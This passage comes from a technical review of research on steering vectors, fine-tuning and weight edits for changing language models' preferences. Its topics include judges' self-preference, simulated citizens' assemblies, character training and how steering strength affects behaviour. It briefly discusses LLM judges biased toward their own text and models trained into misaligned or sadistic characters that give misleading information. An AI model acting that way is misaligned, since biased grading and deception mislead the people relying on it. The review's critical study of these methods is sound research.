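Pan and colleagues accept that some values are genuinely related, but they distinguish this from "geometric leakage", which they say is never desirable. A user who wants two related values to rise together can request both. But the Gram matrix measures only how much two vectors overlap, not why, so the correction removes both a shared tendency to be opinionated and a real connection between caring and concern for all people. Subtracting only the component common to all the vectors would leave the other relations between values in place.

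Individual people's answers to the same questions would give a better standard for how much spillover to expect than the correlation across countries, because country averages can be much more strongly correlated than the values of individuals within those countries. Dang and colleagues already have answers from 65 people to a sample of their dilemmas. With a larger group, they could calculate how far people who differ on one axis also differ on the other, and compare this with the movement that steering produces in a model.

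## Steering a model's preference for its own text

Developers often use language models as judges, to grade answers or pick the better of two, and the verdicts help to train and rank other models. A judge that compares its own text with another author's tends to pick its own, which researchers call self-preference. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this tendency from Llama-3.1-8B with steering vectors. Three of their four vectors reversed 97% of the judgements that the researchers counted as biased. Most of the vectors also reversed the majority of cases in which Llama had preferred its own text for good reason. The steering therefore spilled over onto sound judgements that produce the same output as the biased ones, rather than onto a neighbouring value.

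### Justified and unjustified self-preference

Llama and GPT-3.5 each wrote a one-sentence summary of 1,000 BBC news articles, and Llama then chose the better summary of each pair. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and dropped those on which the order decided the answer. They measured self-preference as the average over all articles of

P(Llama picks its own summary) − P(Llama picks the other summary).

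A judge that picks its own summary 70% of the time scores 0.4. That score is a sign of bias only if fewer than 70% of its summaries are better, so the researchers needed a separate measure of quality. They used a method from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen et al., 2025), which takes the judgments of uninvolved models as the standard. Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted on each pair, and the majority vote determined which summary counted as better.

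| Llama picks | The outside judges prefer | Type of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| its own summary | GPT-3.5's | unjustified self-preference |
| its own summary | Llama's | justified self-preference |
| GPT-3.5's summary | GPT-3.5's | unbiased agreement |

The study leaves out a fourth type, in which Llama picks GPT-3.5's summary over its own better one, as an overcorrected judge would.

Llama judged the summaries under two prompts, the first of which hid who wrote each summary. The second labelled each summary with its writer and told Llama to "consider your own writing preferences", which comes close to asking for self-preference. The labels themselves can also affect the judgement. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* found that models favour the name of the model they take themselves to be. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant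 self-preference without labels, after controlling for quality and for how severe each judge was. The prompt without labels is therefore the better test of a preference for the text itself.

### Two ways to build the vector

Barzdukas and colleagues built two kinds of vector. The first is a difference of means, unbiased judgements minus biased ones, with activations recorded at the last ten tokens of every layer. For the second, they used gradient descent to find the vector that minimises

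−log P(GPT-3.5's summary) − log(1 − P(Llama's summary)).

The optimization ran for 20 steps on pairs where the outside judges preferred GPT-3.5's summary but Llama was most confident in its own. The loss is lowest when Llama always picks GPT-3.5's summary, and nothing in it rewards Llama for keeping a justified preference for its own summary.

The optimised vectors worked best at layers 14 to 16 of 32. Ackerman and Panickssery had found that a related vector worked best at the same layers in an earlier Llama model (*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, 2024).

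### How many judgements changed

The table gives the share of judgements that each method reversed. A good method would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two.

| Method | Unjustified self-preference | Justified self-preference | Unbiased agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Difference of means, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
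| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Preference training here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model's weights to favour the approved answer in each pair over the rejected one. DPO corrected only half as many unjustified choices as the best vectors but did far less damage. The comparison in the last two columns favours DPO because, unlike the vectors, it was trained to keep sound judgements. Its training data included all three types of judgement, with the correct answer for each.

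A written warning about self-preference corrected none of the unjustified choices. The paper also reports 100% for justified self-preference and 88% for unbiased agreement. These figures make more sense as the share of judgements that stayed the same, in which case the warning changed very little. If they were rates of reversal, the warning would have overturned every justified choice of Llama's own summary and no unjustified ones, which is hard to believe. The warning also included an instruction to keep choosing its own summary if it was "objectively better", so a model confident in its choice had no reason to change it.

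The paper describes no separate test set, so all of these rates may be too favourable. It also doesn't use a random vector as a control. If a random vector reversed half of the judgements in every column, the optimised vectors' results would be less impressive.

### Why sound judgements changed too

Llama picked its own summary in the first two columns, and the difference-of-means vectors mostly changed that answer whether or not it was right. They left most of the third column unchanged because Llama had already picked the other summary. One would expect this from a vector that steers Llama toward the other summary rather than toward judging fairly.

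The vector probably captures Llama's choice of its own summary as well as its bias, because the researchers built it from two averages that differ in both. All of the biased judgements end with Llama picking its own summary, while the unbiased ones include cases where it picked GPT-3.5's. Comparing unjustified with justified self-preference would hold the choice constant, and any remaining direction would be a better candidate for the bias.

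A fixed vector can in principle correct a bias without harming sound judgements. Suppose that the log-odds of Llama picking its own summary are

m = q + b,

where q is positive if its own summary is better and negative if it is worse, and b is a constant bias. If b = 1, a slightly better summary with q = 0.5 has m = 1.5, and a slightly worse one with q = −0.4 has m = 0.6. Llama picks its own both times. A vector that lowers m by exactly 1 reverses the second choice and keeps the first, but one that lowers it by 3 reverses both.

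The reversal rates of 97% and 87% look like the second case. Weaker steering would help only if Llama were usually more confident when its preference was justified. If it is about equally confident in justified and biased preferences, no single steering strength can separate them, because the activations along that direction don't distinguish the two.

Barzdukas and colleagues also report that steering brought Llama's average probability of picking its own summary close to the share of pairs in which outside judges preferred it. This match is weak evidence of fairness. If the judges prefer Llama's summary in 50 of 100 pairs, a steered model can match that share by picking its own summary only in the other 50, which means it disagrees with the judges on all 100.

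### One direction or several

The authors infer that Llama's representation of self-preference is at least partly linear, because the vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified choices both with and without labels. The same vectors were unreliable on the other judgements, so the authors also infer that self-preference involves several directions or a nonlinear representation. They suggest that unjustified self-preference may have its own linear direction, with the two kinds of sound judgement represented elsewhere.

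A single direction for choosing one author over the other would be enough to explain the difference-of-means results. The optimised vectors are harder to explain this way. With the authors hidden, the vector reversed half of the unbiased agreements, making Llama switch to its own, worse summary. A push away from Llama's own text cannot do that. Reversal rates of 47% and 50% are also about what one would get if the steered model picked at random. According to the paper, order effects obstructed the signal, and a vector that partly controls whether Llama answers "1" or "2" might account for some of these reversals.

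Changing the text instead of the activations gives better evidence that self-preference has several sources. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) replaced a few words with synonyms to make a judge's own writing harder to recognise, and self-preference fell. When the differences in style were removed more thoroughly, it rose again, so style is probably not the only source. A judge may also favour an answer because it agrees with the content, and a vector that suppressed the response to style would leave that agreement in place.

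### Whether the biased judgements were biased

Steering reversed 97% of the self-preferences that outside judges had labelled unjustified, but human checks cast doubt on many of those labels. People agreed with the outside judges on 84.7% of the justified self-preferences and 90.5% of the unbiased agreements, but on only 43.8% of the supposedly unjustified cases. Assuming the checkers had to pick one summary, they agreed with Llama's choice in the other 56.2%. By the human standard, at most 44 of the 97 reversals in every 100 such cases were improvements.

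The same figures give a rough estimate of steering's overall effect. Human agreement was 80.2% overall, so if the dataset contains only the three types, between 11% and 22% of it must be unjustified self-preference. For example, 100 judgements could consist of 16 unjustified self-preferences, 49 justified ones and 35 unbiased agreements. Llama would then agree with the outside judges on 84 of them before steering. With the authors hidden, the difference-of-means vector would correct about 16 judgements and overturn about 51, lowering agreement to 49. DPO would correct about 8 and overturn about 8, leaving agreement roughly unchanged. In any mix that fits the human figures, the vector lowers agreement unless justified self-preferences make up less than about 4% of all judgements.

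Largely the same team later questioned how much of this behaviour is self-preference at all. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that judges are less reliable on questions they answered badly themselves. A judge that guesses on such questions will pick its own inferior answer half of the time without favouring it. As a control, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and computed

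Δ = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer),

with the same better answer as the rival both times. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way exceeded the control. For Llama-3.1-8B, the usual measure was 37.6% on questions about truthfulness and 32.9% on mathematics problems. The excess over the control was 9.1 points for truthfulness and −4.7 for mathematics, so on mathematics Llama picked other models' wrong answers slightly more often than its own.

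Roytburg and colleagues also tested summaries from the collection used in the steering study, but with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges. Both were about 20 points less likely to pick their own inferior summaries than another model's. The steering study used Llama, which may behave differently, so there may still have been a bias to remove. But Roytburg and colleagues warn that interventions of this kind risk targeting the wrong cause. A vector built without the control could mostly represent how Llama chooses when it can't tell which summary is better.

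Other recent measurements also find less self-preference than early work suggested. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. Because every model judged text by all five, Żatuchin could separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference that all the judges shared. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. Models chose model-written text only 1.9 percentage points more often on average when it was their own (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). By Żatuchin's account, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine disfavoured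 it. A vector that always steers a judge away from its own text would increase the bias of the nine that already disfavour it.

### Vectors for authorship and for other biases

Attempts to steer whether a model recognises its own writing have had a similar problem. Self-recognition and self-preference seem to be related, since fine-tuning that improved the first also strengthened the second in 2024 experiments listed by MATS, a research training programme. Ackerman and Panickssery built their vector from 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, whose authorship Llama-3-8B had identified correctly. They also removed the component linked to answering "yes", "A" or "I". At the best settings, steering made the model claim every text as its own, or deny every text, whoever had written it. On an unrelated yes-or-no task, positive steering had no effect at the most effective layer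 and negative steering had a modest effect. The vector was therefore fairly specific to authorship, but it controlled whether the model claimed a text rather than whether the claim was correct.

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) found the same in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B by steering along a direction related to how uncertain the model is about the next token. Without steering, the model gave an average probability of 0.85 that it had written a summary when it had, and 0.16 when a human had, and was right 90% of the time. Strong steering raised both probabilities to about 0.99. Since humans wrote half of the summaries, accuracy must have fallen to about 50%.

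*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of other biases in Llama-3.1-8B, shows how to build a more selective vector. The researchers compared activations for the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a note that most reviewers had found it unhelpful. With most of their cues the answer stayed identical, so the difference in activations could not reflect its quality. They also limited the strength of steering so that the judge still ranked answers in much the same order. Random vectors, used as a control, had less than a tenth of the effect. Subtracting the vector brought unfairly lowered scores back close to normal. However, they tested this correction only on answers whose scores the cue had already lowered, so its effect on fair scores is unclear.

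The equivalent for self-preference would be to show Llama the same summary twice, labelled once as its own and once as GPT-3.5's. This would isolate the effect of the label, but not the effect of a familiar style. The correction would then need to be tested on all four types of judgement, including the one that *Breaking the Mirror* left out.

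## Changing preferences through training

A steering vector affects a model only while someone is adding it to the activations. Training changes the weights, so its effects are present every time the model runs. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, an approach they call utility control. On held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

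### Preferences from a simulated assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to represent a population, who discuss a contested issue and try to reach a consensus. To simulate one, the researchers drew six profiles from US census data for each question. Each profile listed the citizen's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. The researchers then assigned each citizen to the Democratic or Republican party with equal probability. Llama-3.3-70B played each citizen and voted for one of two outcomes.

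The citizens never talk to each other, so the result is closer to an opinion poll than to an assembly. The instructions aren't neutral either, because Democrats are told not to "assume far left ideologies" and Republicans not to "assume moderate ideologies". That may have been meant to offset a left-wing lean in Llama, but it makes the target depend partly on the researchers' wording.

The share of votes for outcome A became the target probability p. Fine-tuning then minimised

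−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the model answering "A" and "B". The loss is lowest when P(A) = p, so the model learns how strong a preference is as well as which way it goes. After a vote of four to two, for example, it learns to choose A two thirds of the time. To limit side effects, the researchers added a second term,

Σₗ ‖hₗ(new) − hₗ(old)‖²,

which penalises changes to the activations at every layer l on ordinary instructions.

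### How far the new preferences reached

The model was trained on 10,196 questions and tested on another 2,550. Its disagreement with the assembly fell from 26.8% to 9.4%. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise in the votes. If 60% of all simulated citizens prefer A, a group of six will produce a majority for B 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time. Even a model that had learned the population's preferences perfectly would sometimes disagree with the assembly.

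However, the held-out questions are a fairly easy test of generalisation. All the questions pair the same 373 outcomes, so each outcome appears in about 55 training questions on average. A model that learned one new utility for each outcome would do well on pairs it had never seen. The result shows that the model acquired a consistent new ranking, but not that it would apply the assembly's values to new outcomes. Leaving out whole topics, as Gilg and colleagues did with their probes, would test that.

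Mazeika and colleagues report one result on a broader bias. They compared the model's utilities for US policies with those of simulated politicians and found its political bias "visibly reduced" on a two-dimensional map, but they give no figure for the change. Their sample of outcomes also includes a national carbon tax, so the training data probably covered some political preferences. The same 70-billion-parameter Llama simulated both the citizens and the politicians, so any stereotypes in that model could affect both the target and the test. The result is some evidence of generalisation, but we can't infer much from it about biases unrelated to the training questions.

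The researchers also tested free-text answers. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and counted how often it named the option with the highest utility. The rate fell from 36.6% to 30.0% after training, which they describe as mostly preserved. It's hard to infer from this that the new preferences affect free-text answers, because the same option can be the favourite before and after training. Counting only the questions on which the old and new utilities favour different answers would be more informative.

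Judged by the standards applied to steering, utility control had a large effect, but its selectivity is uncertain. The researchers report that the second loss term preserved the model's general performance, but they give no scores. They also didn't look for the direction or mechanism behind the new choices.

### Training and steering the same characters

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compare training with steering more directly in *Open Character Training*. They gave three small models 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving or misaligned, and wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. They had a larger model answer prompts in character, then used DPO to train the small model to prefer those answers to its own. Next, they trained the small model on 12,000 of its own reflections and conversations with itself. Both stages used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps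 the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose products are added to them.

To measure revealed preferences, the researchers gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt whichever it chose. Another model then guessed the chosen trait from the answer. The three original models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 with each other. After training for the loving character, this rose to 0.87, so training had removed much of the difference between their preferences.

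These changes were broad. The models became less likely to choose traits opposed to the new character, although its description mentioned only desirable traits. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that a model learns the spirit of the description. This is useful for instilling a whole character, but it means that an attempt to change a single preference may also change others.

The researchers next told the models to stop any role-play and answer naturally, then checked whether a classifier could still recognise the character. Prompted characters often disappeared. Steered characters persisted much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and trained characters persisted best on average. Trained characters also survived when the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model had to continue from it. In that test, the classifier's F1 score (1 means no errors) was 0.95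 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Neither this study nor the one on utility control tested whether the trained changes would survive further fine-tuning, which is a harder test of persistence.

Training also produced more coherent text than steering did. A judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the steered one in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of this gap may be due to badly chosen steering strengths, since the strength was difficult to tune.

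They conclude that training had little effect on general abilities except for the misaligned character, whose description includes giving misleading information. Their results are more mixed, and suggest that training even a well-meaning character can have unintended side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. Both drops are about four standard errors. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, its accuracy rose by more than 10 points with the same two characters.

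These experiments measured a character's style more than its choices. The closest comparison for choices is Barzdukas and colleagues' work on self-preference, where DPO corrected half as many biased judgements as the best steering vectors but overturned far fewer sound ones. *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) found that steering beat DPO when both used the same 100 pairs of good and bad answers. But 100 pairs is very little data for DPO, and the aim was to improve mathematics and coding, not to change what a model favours.

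### Whether training keeps the old preference direction

Training could change a preference in at least two ways. The model might keep its old preference direction but change which tasks score highly along it. In that case, a probe fitted to the original model should predict the new preferences. Or the old direction might still represent the old preferences while something else determines the new choices. The probe should then predict the new preferences no better than the original model's utilities do.

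Gilg and colleagues tried this on the Llama-3.1-8B versions of the 11 characters. They measured each character's utilities on 1,000 tasks and applied a probe trained on the original model. For all 11, the probe predicted the character's utilities better than the original model's utilities did. The misaligned character is the most informative case, because its utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's but at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. That gain of 0.39 is almost the same as for the prompted evil character on Gemma. The researchers chose the best of five layers for each character, which somewhat inflates the results.

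They found almost no transfer of probes between the original Qwen-3.5-122B and a version they fine-tuned into a sadist. They trained the sadist on 1,485 examples. Half were sadistic answers, and the other half were medical and financial answers from research on emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. The training worked, as the model picked the harmful task 78% of the time and refused only 4% of the time. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed within about a point of the original's. The original model's probe correlated with the sadist's utilities at only −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the original's utilities at 0.05. On the models they came from, the original's probe reached 0.94 and the sadist's reached 0.71.

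Gilg and colleagues consider this consistent with fine-tuning having installed a partly separate preference structure instead of re-weighting the old direction. But they compare −0.10 with the 0.4 to 0.7 typical of prompted characters, and don't report how the sadist's utilities correlate with the original model's. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much transfer there was. The baseline correlation could be strongly negative, because the sadist's preferences between topics were roughly the reverse of the original model's. If it were −0.5, then −0.10 would be a gain of 0.40, as large as the misaligned Llama's.

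The choice of model may also explain part of the difference. The range of 0.4 to 0.7 comes from Gemma. There is some evidence that Qwen's probe follows characters less well even without fine-tuning: the evil character's prompt reversed the Gemma probe's ranking of harmful and harmless answers, but only narrowed the gap between them on Qwen. Qwen is also much larger, and the researchers suggest that a larger model may have enough capacity to keep different characters' preferences separate.

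The training differed too. The Llama characters were trained with LoRA and mostly changed the model's manner, whereas the sadist training reversed the model's preferences. The researchers also measured the sadist's preferences with a sadist prompt in place, so its activations reflect both the training and the prompt. Testing the probe on the original Qwen with the same prompt would be a simple way to separate these effects. If the probe also failed there, fine-tuning would not be the cause.

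### Fine-tuning that acts like a steering vector

Some fine-tuning works by a simpler mechanism than building a new preference structure. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-3-12B always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in scenarios that didn't label the options as risky or safe. The model then described itself as risky or safe, although it hadn't been trained to describe itself. A LoRA adapter at a single layer worked as well as adapters at all layers.

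The researchers examined the vectors this adapter added to the activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along the same line, so the adapter had in effect learned a steering vector. For the safe version, that vector promoted words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Training a vector directly, with the weights left unchanged, also made the model describe itself correctly. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this analysis to models trained to write insecure code or to play a word game.

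Wang and colleagues suggest that training pushes activations towards a general concept already present in the model. This would explain why a change in choices spreads to self-description. By contrast, the vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues built from a model's choices in one game had little effect on questionnaires. Training on many different scenarios may favour a more general direction than a single game does.

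This kind of training would be hard to detect with an old probe. If fine-tuning adds the same vector v to every activation x at some layer, the probe's prediction there becomes

w·(x + v) + b = w·x + b + w·v.

Every task's score changes by the same amount, w·v, so the probe ranks the tasks in the same order. Even if the probe works perfectly at that layer, the model may still choose differently, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the change.

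The evidence for this account comes mainly from adapters at a single layer, which can change a model in only a few ways. Fine-tuning all the weights may work differently. When models were trained on another task, learning numerical functions, runs with different random seeds produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions, so even where a single vector is enough, it isn't necessarily the only one that works.

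Which layers are trained affects how widely the effects spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), fine-tuning on unsafe behaviour generalised more to other domains when it was applied to earlier layers than to later ones. Steering had its strongest effect at a middle layer, but its generalisation did not consistently rise or fall with depth. The best layer for steering is therefore a poor guide to which layers to train for a narrow change.

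### What preference training does to internal signals

Developers routinely train models on pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six such training methods on three small models. They fitted a probe at each layer to tell better answers from worse ones. The probe's accuracy measures how clearly a model represents the preferences in the training data, which may differ from the preferences it acts on. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe, with its layer in brackets.

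| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% (11) | 89.0% (24) | 76.6% (19) |
| PPO | 84.7% (11) | 89.0% (22) | 76.6% (18) |
| SimPO | 84.6% (11) | 89.1% (24) | 76.6% (18) |
| DPO | 80.3% (13) | 84.7% (20) | 76.7% (18) |
| ORPO | 78.6% (25) | 85.4% (22) | 76.9% (18) |
| GRPO | 94.6% (13) | 94.8% (20) | 81.8% (19) |
| KTO | 95.8% (24) | 97.0% (25) | 92.2% (22) |

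PPO and GRPO use reinforcement learning, and the other four learn directly from the marked answers. GRPO and KTO made the signal clearer in all three models, while DPO and ORPO weakened it in two of them. On Llama, KTO and ORPO also moved the best layer from the first half of the network to near the end. The researchers also used crosscoders, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models at once. Most features survived training, but DPO tended to rotate them and ORPO to weaken them.

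Whether training preserves an old preference signal seems to depend on both the method and the model. Whether the signal was preserved can't be determined from the model's behaviour. Qwen's average score on a conversation test was almost the same after DPO (7.39 out of 10) as after SimPO (7.33), though only DPO had weakened the signal.

Some of the differences may have simpler causes. ORPO badly damaged Llama, whose conversation score fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so a weaker preference signal is unsurprising. PPO and SimPO may not have changed the signal because they barely changed the models. The researchers also fitted each probe on the version of the data that its training method used, which makes the comparison less fair, especially for KTO, whose data label single answers as good or bad. The crosscoder results are even weaker evidence, since about 95% of the features were inactive. Sinha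 and colleagues describe their work as diagnostic and didn't test which changes affect behaviour.

### Writing a direction into the weights

Researchers can also edit weights directly, without training. The simplest edit makes steering permanent. If part of a layer computes Wz + b from its input z, replacing b with b + cv adds the vector cv to that part's output for every token. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) describes a weight edit that improved a small Qwen model's mathematics score and turned out to be a form of activation steering. Making a change last is therefore easy, but a permanent steering vector would have the same side effects as a temporary one.

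A rank-one edit is more flexible. It changes the weight matrix to

W + a v kᵀ,

which adds a(k·z)v to the output. The vector k determines when the edit acts. An input with k·z = 0 is unaffected, while one with k·z = 2 gets a push of 2av. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into edits of this kind, applied to selected attention heads and neurons. With performance on other tasks held equal, it beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. This suggests that choosing where to apply a direction can reduce its side effects, although the study didn't try to change preferences between options.

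The contrastive steering that worked well on Gemma-3-27B's task choices would be difficult to make permanent. A fixed addition to b would push both tasks the same way, so it might not change the choice. A permanent edit would have to act selectively on the kind of task it was meant to favour, for example with a k that responds to mathematics problems and a v that points along the preference direction. Its selectivity would then depend on how well k distinguished mathematics from everything else.

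## Why control is strong in some cases and weak in others

Steering moved Gemma-3-27B's task choices by 98 percentage points and Qwen-3.5-122B's by 6. Much of the variation between cases comes from real differences in vectors, layers and models. Some comes from measuring effects in percentage points, because the same shift in preference changes the percentage more when the model starts near 50/50 than when it already strongly favors one option.

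### One push, different percentages

Under the Thurstonian model, the probability of a choice is an S-shaped function of the difference in utility, steep around 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. An intervention that raises a 50% choice to 67% shifts that difference by about 0.44 units, since Φ(0.44) = 0.67. An option with a 95% chance of being chosen leads by about 1.645 units. The same shift against it cuts the lead to about 1.2 units and the probability to about 89%, a change of 6 points instead of 17. Moving a choice from 1% to 99% takes a shift of about 4.65 units, more than ten times as large.

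The first attempt to steer Gemma's task choices also had an effect of 17 points. Its estimated full swing, from about 33% to 67%, equals 0.88 units of utility. The later experiment's swing was therefore about five times as large in utility, but only three times as large in percentage points.

Even this comparison assumes that the balanced pairs were near-ties. If Gemma instead picked whichever task came first 95% of the time, each task would still have a 50% chance averaged over both orders, but a push of 0.44 units would raise that average only to about 55%. Raising it to 67% would take about 1.24 units, nearly three times the push needed for a true near-tie. The first attempt selected its pairs using averages over both orders, so its vector may have been stronger than estimated from the 17 points. In general, converting an average probability into utility underestimates the push when the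 individual choices start from very different probabilities.

Many studies use log-odds instead, which correspond to the logistic curve. The push from 50% to 67% is then 0.71 units, and a push of the same size in the opposite direction lowers a 95% choice to about 90%. The two scales disagree more at the extremes, but both are better for comparison than percentage points.

### Steering and prompting as shifts in log-odds

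A formula that predicts the effect of steering from its strength and the prompt would explain some of the differences between cases. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose one based on Bayes' rule, under which the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. On a log scale, the multiplication becomes a sum. Their hypothesis is that the model should answer in line with some concept, such as a narcissistic persona, and they call the probability the model gives it a belief. The log-odds are

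log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here m is the steering strength, a is how much one unit of steering adds to the log-odds, and b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. N is the number of examples in the prompt that show the persona, γ is their weight, and α makes each further example count for less.

The steering term follows from assuming that the model represents the concept linearly, so that the log-odds are a weighted sum of activations, w·h, plus a constant. Adding m·d to h would then add m(w·d) to the log-odds, whatever the input. So a is w·d, and a vector at right angles to w would have no effect.

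For example, let a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With 25 examples in the prompt, the log-odds are −6 + 5 = −1, a probability of 27%. One unit of steering raises them to +1, or 73%. With no examples, the same push raises the probability from 0.2% to only 1.8%. The formula also gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α)).

In the example, that number is 36 without steering, 16 with m = 1 and 64 with m = −1.

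Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They used five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, and asked the model whether it would make particular statements. Each persona had 1,000 questions, half with "Yes" as the matching answer and half with "No", so a vector that only favoured "Yes" would not have raised the average. The steering vectors were differences of means, and the prompts contained up to 128 examples. The researchers fitted the formula's four parameters to data from some steering strengths and predicted the model's probabilities at the others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, and the correlation between predicted and observed crossover points was 0.97.

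This is good evidence for the shape of the response, but the strengths left out of the fitting mostly lie between those included, so they are fairly easy to predict. The data also don't show that steering changes a prior, because a vector that biased the answer after the model had weighed the examples would add the same constant. Bigelow and colleagues also report that the formula held only for moderate strengths (up to 3 for three personas and 1.5 for the other two), that steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and that steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini.

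Other studies give mixed support to the idea that the effects of prompts and steering add up. For climate values, combining corrected steering with an instruction had nearly as large an effect as the sum of their separate effects. The results in *Steering the Language Axis* fit less well. Qwen3.5-2B wrote almost no Chinese without an instruction or steering. It answered in Chinese 83% of the time when told to, 90% with steering alone and 95% with both. If the baseline was about 1%, adding the two shifts in log-odds would predict well over 99% with both. The shortfall may come from averaging over varied prompts or from answers that the steering garbled.

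The formula suggests why a preference's starting point matters so much, as in the ceilings on Llama's gifts and on Gemma's liking for harmless tasks. Such a ceiling doesn't mean that the vector is weak. But a has to be fitted, and the largest differences between the cases are probably differences in a, which depends on the vector and the layer.

### How far a model can be pushed

A small a would matter little if experimenters could simply use a larger m. The limit is that strong steering damages the text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure both effects on the same scale. For each prompt they take two matched answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. With P₊ and P₋ for the model's probabilities of producing them, they compute

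preference = log(P₊ / P₋),

validity = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)).

They call validity "utility", but it is unrelated to the utilities fitted to choices. If P₊ is 0.30 and P₋ is 0.10, preference is 1.10 and validity is −0.41. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.15 and 0.01, preference rises to 2.71 while validity falls to −1.66. The model now leans more clearly towards the favourable review but is less likely to write either one. Validity is a rough measure, because any probability the model gives to a third, equally good review lowers it.

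Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The pattern was much the same for all three: preference rose almost linearly at first, then levelled off, while validity was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions.

Their explanation is that the activations of ordinary text occupy a small region of the space of possible activations. A short push stays near that region, where later layers can process the result normally. A long one leaves it, and later layers respond unreliably, which weakens the intended effect along with everything else. They write the preference as

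(a·m + β)·D(m) + b,

where β is the contribution of the unsteered activation. D(m) is close to 1 near the region of ordinary text and shrinks with distance from it. If β and b are zero, a is 1 and D(m) = 1 / (1 + m²/25), a push of 1 has an effect of 0.96, a push of 5 has the maximum effect of 2.5, and a push of 20 has an effect of only 1.2. A curve of this kind would explain why the first attempt on Gemma's task choices peaked at a coefficient of 0.03.

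The fitted curves match the data closely, with R² (the share of variation explained) usually above 0.95. But D(m) has three adjustable parameters for positive steering and three more for negative steering, enough to fit many smooth curves. Preference and validity also have separate versions of D(m). If distance from ordinary activations causes both declines, a single version should fit both, and checking whether it does would be a stricter test.

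Damage from strong steering is well documented. *Steering the Language Axis* reports that moderate steering towards Chinese reduced Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on 200 school science questions from 92% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from badly formatted answers, since accuracy among valid answers was still 92.5%. With strong steering, every answer contained Chinese and none was valid. In the larger set of experiments, sufficiently strong steering caused failures late in the network in all 20 combinations of model and direction examined, typically starting about three quarters of the way through.

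Control therefore depends on how much effect each unit of steering has and how many units the model tolerates. On Gemma's task choices, layer 23 was better on both counts than the later layer used in the first attempt. Control also depends on how the vector is built. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to widen the gap between the matched answers while keeping both probable. On questions about psychopathy, where the unsteered Gemma-2-9B scored 50%, these vectors reached 99%, while a difference of means reached only 53%. The 53% may partly reflect a poor choice of strength or layer, since Bigelow and colleagues used differences of means to change Llama's answers to the same kind of question.

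### Signals that the model does not use

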